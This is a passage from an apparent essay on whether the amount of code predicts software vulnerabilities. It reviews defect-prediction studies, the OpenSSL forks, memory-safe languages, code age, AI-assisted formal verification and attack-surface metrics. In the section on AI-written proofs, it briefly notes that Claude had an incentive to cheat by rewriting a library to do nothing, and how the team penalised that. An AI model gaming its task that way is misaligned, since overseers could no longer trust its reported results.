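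Both depend on the model, but precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that are vulnerable. *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?* (Ferreira, Malik and colleagues, 2016) matched 1,170 of the Linux kernel's 233,903 functions to past vulnerabilities, or about one in 200. Suppose a size-based test correctly flagged 80 percent of these functions and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others, a respectable result by most standards. It would raise 936 correct alarms and about 46,500 false ones, so its precision would be about 2 percent.

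The same thing happened to the model of Chromium that used only line counts. Camilo and colleagues trained it on one release and tested it on the next, as a development team would have to do. For release 11, its precision was 0.29 and its recall was 0.35. For release 35, three years later, recall was still 0.35 but precision had dropped to 0.04. The model had hardly become worse at telling files apart. Given one vulnerable file and one other file at random, it would have ranked the vulnerable one higher 71 percent of the time for release 11 and 66.5 percent of the time for release 35, against 50 percent for a coin toss. What had changed was the base rate, which fell from 12.8 percent of the files to 1.2 percent. (Both figures leave out files that developers had never fixed for any bug. Across all the files in release 35, the rate was 0.28 percent.)

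Zimmermann and colleagues trained the models on two-thirds of the Vista binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. For the best groups of measures, the median precision was 0.67, meaning that about two-thirds of the binaries flagged as vulnerable actually were. But even a model that combined all the measures had a median recall of only about 0.2, so it missed about four in five vulnerable binaries. Recall doubled to 0.4, at a precision of 0.6, when the researchers instead used data on which other components each binary relied on. They suggest that these dependencies reveal what a binary does. Binaries that connect to the internet, for instance, share certain dependencies and are more likely to have vulnerabilities. That explanation favours the exposure view, because it attributes the risk more to what a binary does than to its length.

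Shin, Meneely and colleagues, in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, built models that erred the other way, by flagging too many files. Jain and colleagues credited this work with identifying 80 percent of the vulnerable files. It covered 34 releases of Firefox, each with more than two million lines, and one Red Hat Linux kernel with more than three million lines and 258 known vulnerabilities. Of the 28 measures tested, 24 differed significantly between vulnerable and other files in both projects. Yet fewer than 5 percent of the files flagged by the models built from these measures were vulnerable. Vulnerable files made up less than 1.4 percent of the total, so a model that classified every file as safe would have been right more than 98.6 percent of the time. Shin and colleagues had also trained their models on equal numbers of vulnerable and other files,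 which tends to make a model flag more files.

For one set of Firefox releases, the model that combined all types of measure flagged about 2,640 of some 11,000 files. Shin and colleagues estimate that one engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them at one working day per file.

In Firefox, their models that used only size and complexity measures caught 76 to 86 percent of the vulnerable files while flagging 22 to 34 percent of all files. But the flagged files were the long ones, and they contained 74 to 85 percent of the code. To find the same number of vulnerabilities, a reviewer using the models had to read between 7 percent fewer and 3 percent more lines than one choosing files at random. Finding about 80 percent of the vulnerabilities therefore meant reading about 80 percent of the code, which is roughly what would happen if vulnerabilities were spread evenly over the lines,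 with b close to 1. This supports the claim that more code means more vulnerabilities, but it also suggests that file length is little help in deciding where to look.

Measures of how often the code had changed and who had changed it were better predictors. They reduced the number of lines to inspect by 16 to 42 percent in Firefox and by over 28 percent in the kernel.

### Larger data sets and language models

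A much larger study, *Predicting Software Security Bugs Using Machine Learning and Quality Metrics* (Diouf, Toe and colleagues, 2026), reports far better predictions. The researchers started from Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV), a public database that links many vulnerabilities to the code changes that fixed them. They collected 7,685 security bugs from seven sources, including the main package collections for Python and JavaScript. After some filtering for trivial edits, they labeled every source file that a fix had changed as "buggy" and the other files in the same project as clean. This gave 338,442 records, 9.84 percent of them buggy.

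Diouf and colleagues found that the median buggy file had 54 executable statements and the median clean file had 16. This measure of size ranked first or second among 25 measures by every method they tried. Their best model had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.82, even though they trained it on earlier changes and tested it on later ones.

The higher base rate explains only part of the gap between this result and the one for Firefox. If the model kept the same recall and false alarm rate on a project where 1.4 percent of the files were vulnerable, its precision would fall from 95 to about 71 percent, still far above the result of Shin and colleagues, which was below 5 percent. A better learning method may explain some of the rest, as may the way Diouf and colleagues built their data. They included many files twice, once from before the fix and once from after it, and a project with several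 fixes could contribute several versions of the same file. Classifying a file is easier for a model that has already processed a slightly different version than for a reviewer who faces new code. The difference in median size does not depend on the model and appeared in all seven sources. Diouf and colleagues treat size as a warning sign rather than a cause.

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models detect anything in code that simple measures miss. Their dataset was PrimeVul, a collection of 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable, from 755 open-source projects. They trained a conventional classifier on 23 measures of each function's syntax, such as the number of loops, return statements and pointer operations. They compared it with five language models trained to detect vulnerabilities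 and two general-purpose models that they only prompted.

The test used the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. A model would score 20 out of 100 if one in five of its alarms were right and it caught one in five of the vulnerable functions. The simple measures scored 20.3 and the best language model, UniXcoder, scored 20.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The general-purpose model GPT-4o scored 5.3, and random guessing scored 4.4.

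The best single measure was the number of local variables, the named values a function uses internally. It alone achieved more than 90 percent of the score of all 23 measures together. It is probably a stand-in for size, since longer functions usually need more variables. The number of nodes in the syntax tree, which is nearly a direct count of how much code a function contains, also performed well alone. When Weissberg and colleagues left out each measure in turn, the score barely changed, so the measures largely contain the same information. However, none of these tests compares functions of equal length, as El Emam and colleagues did with classes, so having many variables could still add some risk of its own.

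Newer AI systems have since overtaken all the language models in this test. The five specialised ones date from 2024 or earlier, and UniXcoder, with 125 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. The test also gave each model only one function at a time, although many vulnerabilities can't be recognised without the surrounding code. The models that helped Mozilla fix 423 security bugs in April 2026 could search the browser's code for specific faults, which no measure of length can identify. The PrimeVul result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI, but it still shows that a rough count of the code in a function predicts vulnerabilities several times better than chance, although it is wrong most of the time.

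### Comparing whole programs

All of these studies rank parts of programs. Someone choosing between two products needs to compare whole programs, and fewer researchers have tried that. *Large-scale empirical study of important features indicative of discovered vulnerabilities* (Zhang, De Carne De Carnavalet and colleagues, 2019) examined 780 applications with a total of 6,498 vulnerabilities. The study used six types of machine-learning model to test which of 34 application features best explained the number of vulnerabilities. It concluded that an application's complexity is not the only factor, and that human factors also help explain the count. The study counted only discovered vulnerabilities, so a human factor could matter because it leads programmers to make more mistakes or because it leads more people to look for them.

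Cryptographic libraries, the shared code that encrypts most internet traffic, allow a narrower comparison because they do similar work. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) gathered 312 CVEs from eight libraries written in C or C++. Only 27 percent of the vulnerabilities were errors in the cryptography. Memory-handling mistakes accounted for 37 percent, and most of the rest were also ordinary programming errors. This is consistent with the size argument, which concerns mistakes programmers could make in any code.

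Most of the study's evidence on size comes from OpenSSL, the most widely used of the eight libraries it covers. Blessing and colleagues judged that only OpenSSL had enough reliable records to relate vulnerabilities to the amount of new code. For each of four major releases, they calculated the net number of lines added and counted the vulnerabilities it introduced that were later found.

| OpenSSL release | Net lines added | Vulnerabilities introduced | Per thousand lines |
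|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 (2005) | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 (2010) | 15,510 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 1.0.1 (2012) | 18,766 | 33 | 1.8 |
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 22,236 | 25 | 1.1 |

Together the four releases introduced about 1.2 known vulnerabilities for every thousand lines added. Blessing and colleagues summarise this as at least one per thousand, because there must be others not yet found. They also report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the size of a release and its number of vulnerabilities, but the figures in the table give only 0.4. The difference hardly matters with four releases, because a correlation of 0.8 or more would turn up one time in six even if size had no effect.

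Release 1.0.1 breaks the pattern, because it introduced the most vulnerabilities but added the second-least code. One of those vulnerabilities was Heartbleed, which let attackers read the private memory of web servers. When Heartbleed became public in April 2014, many people started searching OpenSSL for more vulnerabilities.

Heartbleed also led two groups to make smaller copies of OpenSSL, which gave researchers something close to an experiment in deleting code. The developers of the operating system OpenBSD created LibreSSL and removed about 60,000 of OpenSSL's 269,179 lines, mostly support for old systems and outdated protocols. Google created BoringSSL for its own products and removed about 180,000. Blessing and colleagues checked by hand which of 59 OpenSSL vulnerabilities were still present in each copy. All 59 were already in OpenSSL at the time of the split, but nobody reported them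 until after both copies were out.

LibreSSL had lost 22 percent of OpenSSL's code and 15 of the 59 vulnerabilities (25 percent). BoringSSL had lost about 70 percent of the code and 24 of the vulnerabilities (41 percent). Deleting code clearly removed vulnerabilities, and this is better evidence than a correlation because the code had the same authors and history, and the researchers looked for the same flaws in all three versions. Nobody knew about those flaws when the developers decided what to delete, so they removed them by chance rather than by fixing them.

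Blessing and colleagues describe the relationship between code removed and vulnerabilities removed as linear, but only LibreSSL's figures fit that. In the power law, LibreSSL's figures imply a b of about 1.2, and BoringSSL's imply about 0.4. The code that Google deleted had about a third as many known vulnerabilities per thousand lines as the code it kept, so BoringSSL inherited 24 fewer of the vulnerabilities than OpenSSL but had almost twice as many per line. The obsolete ciphers may have been safer than the code that every connection runs through, or fewer people may have searched them for vulnerabilities.

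The comparison has limits even for these three programs. It covers only vulnerabilities that came from OpenSSL, not those that the LibreSSL and BoringSSL teams introduced while reworking the code. It is also weak evidence of how long the benefit lasts, because all three libraries have grown since the split. By 2020, LibreSSL was roughly as large as OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed was disclosed.

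Counting public records would have led to a very different answer. From 2010 to 2020, the National Vulnerability Database listed 153 vulnerabilities for OpenSSL, six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. Yet the manual check found that 44 of the 59 flaws affected LibreSSL and 35 affected BoringSSL. Anyone relying on the database would have thought BoringSSL was much safer than OpenSSL, and might have attributed that to its small size.

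Comparisons between unrelated programs are even harder to interpret. Blessing and colleagues calculated how many CVEs several programs gained per thousand lines of code added between about 2010 and 2015. The figure was 1.19 for OpenSSL, 0.40 for Ubuntu Linux and 0.29 for Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. They conclude that cryptographic code produces vulnerabilities at up to three times the rate of other code. But Ubuntu added 62 times as many lines as OpenSSL, so a value of b below 1 could produce a similar gap. The rush to search OpenSSL for vulnerabilities after Heartbleed could too. Mozilla's cryptographic library, NSS, added fewer lines than OpenSSL but had a rate of 0.45, close to Ubuntu's, so subject and size alone don't explain OpenSSL's high rate.

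## Does size still matter once language, age and scrutiny are taken into account?

A difference in vulnerability density like the one between OpenSSL and NSS can cancel out a difference in size. A program with twice as much code as another but half the density has the same expected number of vulnerabilities, so size is a good basis for comparing programs only if density varies much less than size does.

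Walden, Doyle and colleagues, in *Java vs. PHP*, measured flaw density in 25 open-source web applications, 14 written in PHP and 11 in Java. They ran the same commercial analysis tool on versions from 2006 and 2008 and counted four types of flaw that it could find in both languages, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into something like a search box. In 2006 the PHP programs had between 0.03 and 121 flaws per thousand lines, a range of about 4,000 to one, although the longest program was only about 65 times as long as the shortest. The Java programs varied less, from 0.52 to 14.39. In earlier work on PHP programs, 18 percent of the tool's alarms were false, but errors of that size cannot explain such a spread.

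A rough calculation shows how much this weakens comparisons by size. Suppose that density is unrelated to size and that densities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A single factor, f, can then describe the spread. If f is 3, about two-thirds of programs have a density between a third of the median and three times the median. When one program is k times as long as another, the chance that it also has more vulnerabilities is

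P = Φ(ln k / (√2 ln f))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value.

| Spread of densities (f) | Twice as long | 10 times as long | 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 3 | 67% | 93% | over 99% |
| 10 | 58% | 76% | 92% |

The 2006 ranges imply an f of about 3 for the Java programs and about 11 for the PHP programs. A buyer who knew only that one PHP program was twice as long as another would do little better than chance at picking the safer one, but would usually pick correctly if one were a hundred times longer. Lie's proposal to cut trusted code from millions of lines to tens of thousands therefore has much better support than a claim that a program is safer because its rival has twice the code.

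### Programming language

Java had a far better reputation for security than PHP, and its programs did have fewer of the four flaws per line.

| | Lines of code | Flaws | Flaws per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, 2006 | 870,000 | 5,425 | 6.25 |
| PHP, 2008 | 1.4 million | 3,318 | 2.36 |
| Java, 2006 | 5 million | 5,801 | 1.15 |
| Java, 2008 | 11 million | 7,045 | 0.63 |

The Java programs ended up with 21 percent more flaws, but their flaw density almost halved because the amount of code more than doubled. In the PHP programs the number of flaws fell, but code growth alone would have lowered the density from 6.25 to about 3.9. Three of the 14 PHP programs accounted for most of the reduction in flaws, and flaw density rose in more than half of the 14.

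Walden and colleagues concluded that language is not an important consideration for secure web applications, because programs in the same language differed from each other much more than PHP differed from Java. When they counted every type of flaw the tool could detect, PHP's flaw density in 2006 was 1.5 times Java's instead of 5.4 times, although the tool looked for 30 types in Java and only 13 in PHP. PHP programmers also seem to need fewer lines for the same job, so comparing flaws per line makes PHP look worse than comparing them per feature would.

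However, PHP and Java both prevent ordinary buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, so the study could not test the biggest difference between languages, memory safety. Google's Android team has much better evidence on that. Around 2019 it began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new code, including Rust, which gives programmers about as much low-level control as C and C++. According to Google (2024), memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and the number of these flaws also fell.

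*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust and about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in roughly five million lines, a buffer overflow in an image decoder that Google fixed before release. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even at 1.1 per million lines, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, Rust's density would be about 900 times lower than that of C and C++.

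Android's Rust code is fairly new, so people have had less time to find flaws in it, while the vulnerability rate for C and C++ is a historical figure, and Vander Stoep does not explain how it was calculated. Extra scrutiny may also have helped Rust. About 4 percent of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler would otherwise forbid. At the C and C++ rate, those roughly 200,000 lines would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests several reasons, including that reviewers look harder at those blocks.

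Above all, these densities leave out every vulnerability that has nothing to do with memory, such as a missing password check. Google puts the industry norm for memory-safety vulnerabilities at 70 percent of the total. At that rate, C code with 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines should have about 430 others. If Rust programmers make these other mistakes just as often per line, the expected numbers of vulnerabilities for a C program and two longer Rust programs are as follows.

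| Program | Memory-safety | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 lines of C | 50 | 21 | 71 |
| 100,000 lines of Rust | 0.02 | 43 | 43 |
| 500,000 lines of Rust | 0.1 | 214 | 214 |

The 100,000-line Rust program has fewer expected vulnerabilities than the C program, despite being twice as long, but the 500,000-line Rust program has three times as many as the C program. The expected numbers are equal when the Rust program is about 3.3 times as long as the C program, so Rust's thousand-to-one advantage in memory safety shrinks to about three to one per line when all kinds of vulnerabilities are counted.

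The break-even point could well be higher. Google's engineers withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. If Rust's other vulnerabilities were also a quarter as common, the Rust program could be 13 times as long and still break even. According to Google, memory-safety flaws also tend to be more severe and more likely to be exploited than other kinds, so a buyer might reasonably give them extra weight. Still, halving the code helps a developer who has chosen Rust about as much, proportionally, as one who has chosen C.

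### Old code and new code

Android had fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2024 even though most of its code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that this code was getting older, and old code has fewer vulnerabilities left in it. If developers have the same chance each year of finding and fixing any given vulnerability, the density of code that is t years old is

d(t) = d(0)e^(−t/λ)

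where d(0) is the density of new code and λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability. Google cites a 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues which confirmed that lifetimes in open-source projects follow this kind of curve. With the lifetimes from that study, five-year-old code has a density 3.4 times lower than new code. With those from Android and Google's browser project Chromium, it is 7.4 times lower. These ratios correspond to average lifetimes of about 4.1 and 2.5 years.

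On these figures, age can outweigh a large difference in size. If both programs started at the same density, a million lines of ten-year-old code would contain about as many vulnerabilities as 87,000 lines of new code, assuming the longer vulnerability lifetime, or 18,000 lines, assuming the shorter. Rewriting old code in a safer language could therefore not be worth the effort. If the rates in the Rust comparison apply to new code, C code would start with 1,430 vulnerabilities per million lines and have about 420 after five years, roughly as many as new Rust code. Google likewise sees no need to rewrite all its existing unsafe code, and concentrates on new code.

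Older evidence from the operating system OpenBSD is less encouraging. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD releases. Code unchanged since the start of that period made up 61 percent of the final version, and 62 percent of the vulnerabilities reported during the period were already present when it began. Old code thus had about its proportional share of vulnerabilities, although people had had longer to search it. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time, but half of them took at least 2.6 years to be reported. Walden and colleagues contrast this decline with Li and colleagues' finding that security problems increased over time in Mozilla and Apache.

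The decades-old bugs that AI models found in 2026, including a 20-year-old one in Firefox, are consistent with the claim that old code is safer, because the curve predicts that a few bugs will survive that long. With an average lifetime of 4.1 years, about 0.7 percent of vulnerabilities would remain after 20 years, so a browser that once had 5,000 would have nearly 40 left.

However, these bugs expose a weakness in the estimates. Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only after somebody has found it. Flaws that fuzzers and reviewers miss can stay in the code for decades without affecting the average, until someone invents a better way to search. Mozilla's record month would allow a fairer test if someone dated all 423 fixed bugs and compared them with the amount of surviving code of each age. If old code turned out to have nearly as many bugs per line as new code, then it had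 seemed safer mostly because earlier methods had already found the bugs they could detect.

Age makes a program safer only if people keep looking for vulnerabilities and fixing them.

### Unequal scrutiny

Walden and colleagues used an analysis tool because public records were too uneven to compare the two languages. The CVE catalogue had 494 entries for the PHP programs and six for the Java programs. By that count PHP was about 80 times worse, but in 2006 the tool flagged slightly fewer flaws in the PHP programs than in the Java ones. Twelve of the 14 PHP programs were more popular than any of the Java ones, so more people probably looked for flaws in them.

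Unequal scrutiny can create a link between size and known vulnerabilities, because a popular program tends to attract both more features and more bug hunters. It can also hide a link. Suppose two programs, one of 50,000 lines and one of 500,000, each have one vulnerability per thousand lines, and each has a review team that can read 50,000 lines without missing anything. Both teams find 50 vulnerabilities. Size would then appear to make no difference (a b of 0 in the power law), and the larger program would appear to have a tenth as many vulnerabilities per line. In fact, the larger program has ten times as many vulnerabilities, and 450 of them are still unknown.

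Researchers can reduce this problem by searching every program in the same way. *Keel* (2026) describes a small example with two programs that do the same job inside the Linux kernel, which is to check proofs that code supplied by users is safe to run. One of them, Keel, has itself undergone formal verification, and the other has not. Keel's developers fed both programs the same 64 million or so altered proof files. They found five bugs in the unverified checker, two of which no other method had revealed, while Keel never crashed, hung or misused memory. Both programs got equal effort, so unequal scrutiny cannot explain this difference. (Keel's developers did design the test, and one pair of programs cannot separate the effect of proof from that of general care.)

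A study that controls for scrutiny can equalize either the effort per line or the total effort per program. To compare vulnerability densities, it should equalize effort per line, which means searching a program of 500,000 lines ten times as long as one of 50,000. To find out which program an attacker with a fixed budget is more likely to break, it should equalize total effort. A large program could have many more vulnerabilities and still be no easier to break on that budget, if they were thinly spread and hard to find.

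A study could also estimate how many vulnerabilities nobody has found. If one team finds 40 in a program and another, working independently, finds 30, including 12 of the first team's, the second team has found 30 percent of the first team's 40. If its 30 are also 30 percent of all the vulnerabilities in the program, the total is about 100. The real total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones.

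AI scanners now make large studies of this kind practical because the same model can search many programs with the same instructions and budget. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects this way. Researchers could combine such counts with each project's size and the effort spent on it to estimate how much of the link with size remains when scrutiny is equal.

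### What seL4's proof covered and cost

Formal verification avoids the problem of unequal search effort, because a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including inputs that no tester would try. The best-known example is seL4, the microkernel that Martins and Pinto judged more secure than the shorter Bao. seL4's developers proved that its C code does what a mathematical specification of the kernel requires. This rules out memory errors, crashes and any other departure from the specification in that code. The original proof assumed that the compiler, start-up code and hardware worked correctly, and later proofs removed some of those assumptions.

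The kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-QED*. *Securing Monolithic Kernels using Compartmentalization* (Lim, Eyers and colleagues, 2024) puts the effort at 11 person-years. The two figures are compatible because the developers spent about nine of the 20 years on tools and methods that other projects could reuse. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

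Linux 6.4 had about 24 million lines of code. Verifying all of them with the same effort per line as seL4 would take between 29,000 and 55,000 person-years. In 2024, Lim, Eyers and colleagues thought that existing methods did not scale to a kernel of that size.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

The October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem reduced the human effort of verification by having Claude write the proofs and by reusing fuzz harnesses in place of new specifications. Fuzz harnesses are short programs that open-source developers already use to feed random data to their libraries. Anthropic and Theorem's software compiles each library and its harness into one program, adding checks that turn any invalid memory access into a crash. It then combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a statement that the program does not crash on any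 input under 64 MB. Claude tries to prove the statement, and a program called Rocq checks the proof.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and tries to prove the same statement about the new version. This creates an incentive to cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, so it cannot crash. The team penalised patches and rewarded Claude for proving which inputs each patch affected.

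*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the project produced about 180 million lines of proof, and EconoTimes reports that it took a few weeks. The project covered 239 harnesses and uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer would be unlikely to try. Anthropic is also publishing the statements that Claude could not prove.

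These proofs establish much less about a library than seL4's does about its kernel, even within the model. A harness usually calls a few of the library's functions in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that use. In *Pre-QED*, Lim and colleagues construct a small library whose harness opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. A proof can show that this never fails. But a program that reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte file and then asks for another 40 will read 16 bytes past the end. Reading a file in pieces is a normal way to use such a library, so the library is vulnerable even though the proof is valid.

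Lim and colleagues measured how common such gaps might be in 29 of the 32 subjects whose proofs are public. On average, the harnesses called only 22.1 percent of the functions each library offers to other programs. When their figures are grouped by size, the largest libraries had the least coverage.

| Size of library | Number of libraries | Average share of functions called |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 11 | 36% |
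| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 11 | 17% |
| Over 50,000 lines | 7 | 9% |

This overstates what the proofs cover, because a harness may call every function but use each in only one way. The proofs also apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, an open processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Eight days after the announcement, however, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof about a complete Linux program on x86.

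### Does cheaper proof remove the need for small code?

AI can also help prove much deeper properties. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days with AI agents writing the proofs. The kernel was not designed for verification, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder. Even if both researchers worked on nothing else, they spent at most one-fifteenth as much human time per line as seL4's developers. The two projects proved different things, though. The xv6 proof shows that user programs cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, but it does not rule out data leaking from one program to another.

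In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected cheaper proofs to let people verify much more software. xv6 and the 123 libraries support this and weaken the old argument that code must be small because proof is so expensive. Several of those libraries have more than 100,000 lines, over ten times as many as seL4. Size still matters to people who plan such work, though. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor still treats widely used code bases of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets.

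Small trusted components also remain necessary, because people do not read these proofs. Rocq, a proof checker, checked the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 proof so that Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to. A mistake in Rocq could undermine everything that depends on it, which is a strong reason to keep such a checker small. The hardware models matter just as much. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the RISC-V model they had been trusting. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of the compression library zlib and found a buffer overflow in the software that runs it, which the proof did not cover.

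Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Most code has no published standard that settles this, but some programs do. For example, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the official description of its format.

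Lim and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of what to prove. They had AI agents read each library's code and documentation and write a new harness that calls its functions in any permitted order. These harnesses called 89.3 percent of the functions on average. Nobody has yet proved the harnesses free of crashes, which is harder because the proof must cover call sequences of any length.

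Someone also has to check that each harness allows every legitimate use and no others, because a mistake would make the proof misleading. Lim and colleagues reviewed their harnesses by hand. They left out the encryption libraries OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each offers more than 2,000 functions and its harness would be too long to review properly. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted small designs so that people could inspect the code line by line. With AI-written proofs, people may no longer need to read all the code, but they still need a description of its behaviour that is short enough to check.

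## Is reachable code a better measure than total code?

An attacker cannot exploit code that never runs. A total line count still includes that code, along with drivers for hardware the machine doesn't have and code that runs only for administrators. Engineers who hold the exposure view would therefore count only the code that a particular attacker can reach. This takes more work than counting every line and, unlike a total count, depends on assumptions about the attacker.

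### How to count reachable code

Take an invented remote-access server with ten functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job, and 4,000 lines in total.

| Function | Lines | Who or what calls it |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 100 | Anyone on the network |
| Logger | 100 | Receiver, console |
| Parser | 300 | Receiver |
| New-key reader | 400 | Parser, indirectly |
| Old-key reader | 600 | Parser, indirectly |
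| Login check | 100 | Parser |
| Command runner | 800 | Login check |
| File copier | 700 | Command runner |
| Console | 200 | An administrator at the machine |
| Settings loader | 700 | Console |

The analyst first chooses an attacker, in this case a stranger who can connect over the network but has no password. The entry points are the functions this attacker can call directly, and here the only one is the receiver.

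The analyst next draws the call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. Most of it is easy to draw, because the receiver's source code calls the parser and the logger by name. But the parser picks a key reader from a list, according to the type of key the visitor sends. This is an indirect call, and the analyst has to work out which functions it can reach.

The analyst then removes any function that the build configuration leaves out and marks the barriers, which are functions that stop the attacker from going further. The login check is a barrier because it rejects anyone without a password. The calls from the receiver now lead to five functions with 1,500 lines. Some engineers report the number of lines, and others report the number of reachable symbols (named functions and variables).

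A customer with a valid password can get past the login check and reach 3,100 lines of the server's code. Someone without a password can reach only 900 lines if the server is compiled without the code that reads old keys. A setting that rejects old keys might not reduce the reachable code, though, if the server runs that code before it checks the setting.

In 2013, Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues, in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, turned this procedure into a definition. The attack surface A contains every function that a chain of calls connects to an entry point without passing through a barrier. Its size is

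size(A) = Σ μ(i), summed over every function i in A

where μ(i) is usually the number of lines in function i. It can also be the function's cyclomatic complexity, or 1 if the function has had a known vulnerability and 0 if it has not. Taking away an entry point or adding a barrier can never increase the total.

The definition leaves out barriers such as the login check, even though a stranger runs that check with every login attempt. If the check is faulty, the stranger can also reach the command runner and the file copier. Something like this happened in November 2026 to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access to servers. *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (Hansteen, 2026) relays a warning from OpenSSH's developers about a critical flaw affecting password logins on some Linux systems. Within days, botnets were using the flaw to get past the login, according to *Hackers Exploiting 'SSHole'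 Authentication Bypass in OpenSSH* (Arghire, 2026).

The developers believe the root cause is outside OpenSSH, so a call graph of OpenSSH alone might not have contained it. The flaw affected Linux systems that used musl, a deliberately small C library, and did not use PAM, an add-on login framework. Systems with PAM or the larger glibc library were unaffected, so in this case the systems with less code were vulnerable.

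### Reading the code or watching it run

Static analysis builds the call graph from the source code without running the program. It tends to overcount, mainly because of indirect calls. If a tool cannot determine which functions are in the parser's list, a cautious one includes every function that would fit. If the settings loader fits, the stranger's total rises from 1,500 lines to 2,200. A tool that ignores indirect calls undercounts, reporting only 500 lines and missing both key readers. The Linux kernel uses indirect calls widely, so Kurmus and colleagues combined the call graphs from two tools.

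Run-time tracing records which functions run, so it includes no impossible calls, but it misses rare ones. If all the server's customers have new keys, a trace of the code that runs before login shows 900 lines and omits the code that reads old keys, even though an attacker can trigger that code at any time by sending an old key.

Longer tracing finds more of the kernel functions a program uses, but slowly. *Quantifiable Run-time Kernel Attack Surface Reduction* (Kurmus, Dechand and Kapitza, 2014) describes kRazor, a tool that traces which kernel functions each program uses. The researchers ran it for 403 days on a server that software developers used for their normal work. The database program MySQL took 103 days to use all the kernel functions it would use during those 403 days.

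A trace therefore shows what legitimate work needs, which is less than an attacker can reach unless something blocks the rest. kRazor can block the rest by stopping any program that calls a kernel function outside its list, but this can also stop legitimate work. When the researchers built the lists from only the first fifth of the trace, MySQL later called 38 functions that its list did not allow. Allowing every function in the same source file as one MySQL had used reduced the number to four, and allowing every function in the same directory reduced it to zero.

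But the longer lists also let an attacker reach more code. With lists based on the full 403 days, kRazor cut the kernel code an attacker could reach through MySQL by 81 percent when it allowed only the functions used, 65 percent when it allowed whole files, and 41 percent when it allowed whole directories.

### Kernels built for one job

The 2013 study used tracing to decide what to leave out of the Linux kernel altogether. Linux had more than 11,000 configuration options, and its distributors switch on as many as they can because they don't know what their users will need. Kurmus and colleagues recorded which kernel functions ran while a machine did its normal job. Their software then matched those functions to configuration options and searched for a small configuration that included all the recorded functions. They compiled a new kernel from that configuration without editing any source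 code.

They tried this on a web server and on a workstation that shared files over a network. About ten minutes of tracing was enough for the web server, compared with months for kRazor, because the tailored kernel keeps the whole feature containing each traced function. The trace contained 8,320 functions, while the tailored kernel had 34,880. The tailored kernel ran as fast as the standard one from Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and a security scanner that sent the server unusual requests got essentially the same results from both.

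Kurmus and colleagues measured the kernels' attack surface for two kinds of attacker. The first can attack from anywhere, including through the hardware or a privileged program, so the attack surface is the entire kernel. An ordinary count of trusted code is based on this assumption. The second controls one unprivileged program and tries to take over the kernel through system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The barriers against this attacker include functions that check for administrator powers and drivers for hardware the machine lacks.

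| | Standard kernel | Kernel for the web server | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire kernel: lines | 6,080,858 | 895,513 | 85% |
| Entire kernel: functions with a past CVE | 848 | 338 | 60% |
| Within reach of one program: lines | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 82% |
| Within reach of one program: functions with a past CVE | 485 | 203 | 58% |

A function counts as having a past CVE if developers changed it to fix one in the previous seven years. For the workstation, the number of lines of code fell by 82 and 78 percent, and the number of functions with past CVEs fell by 49 and 47 percent.

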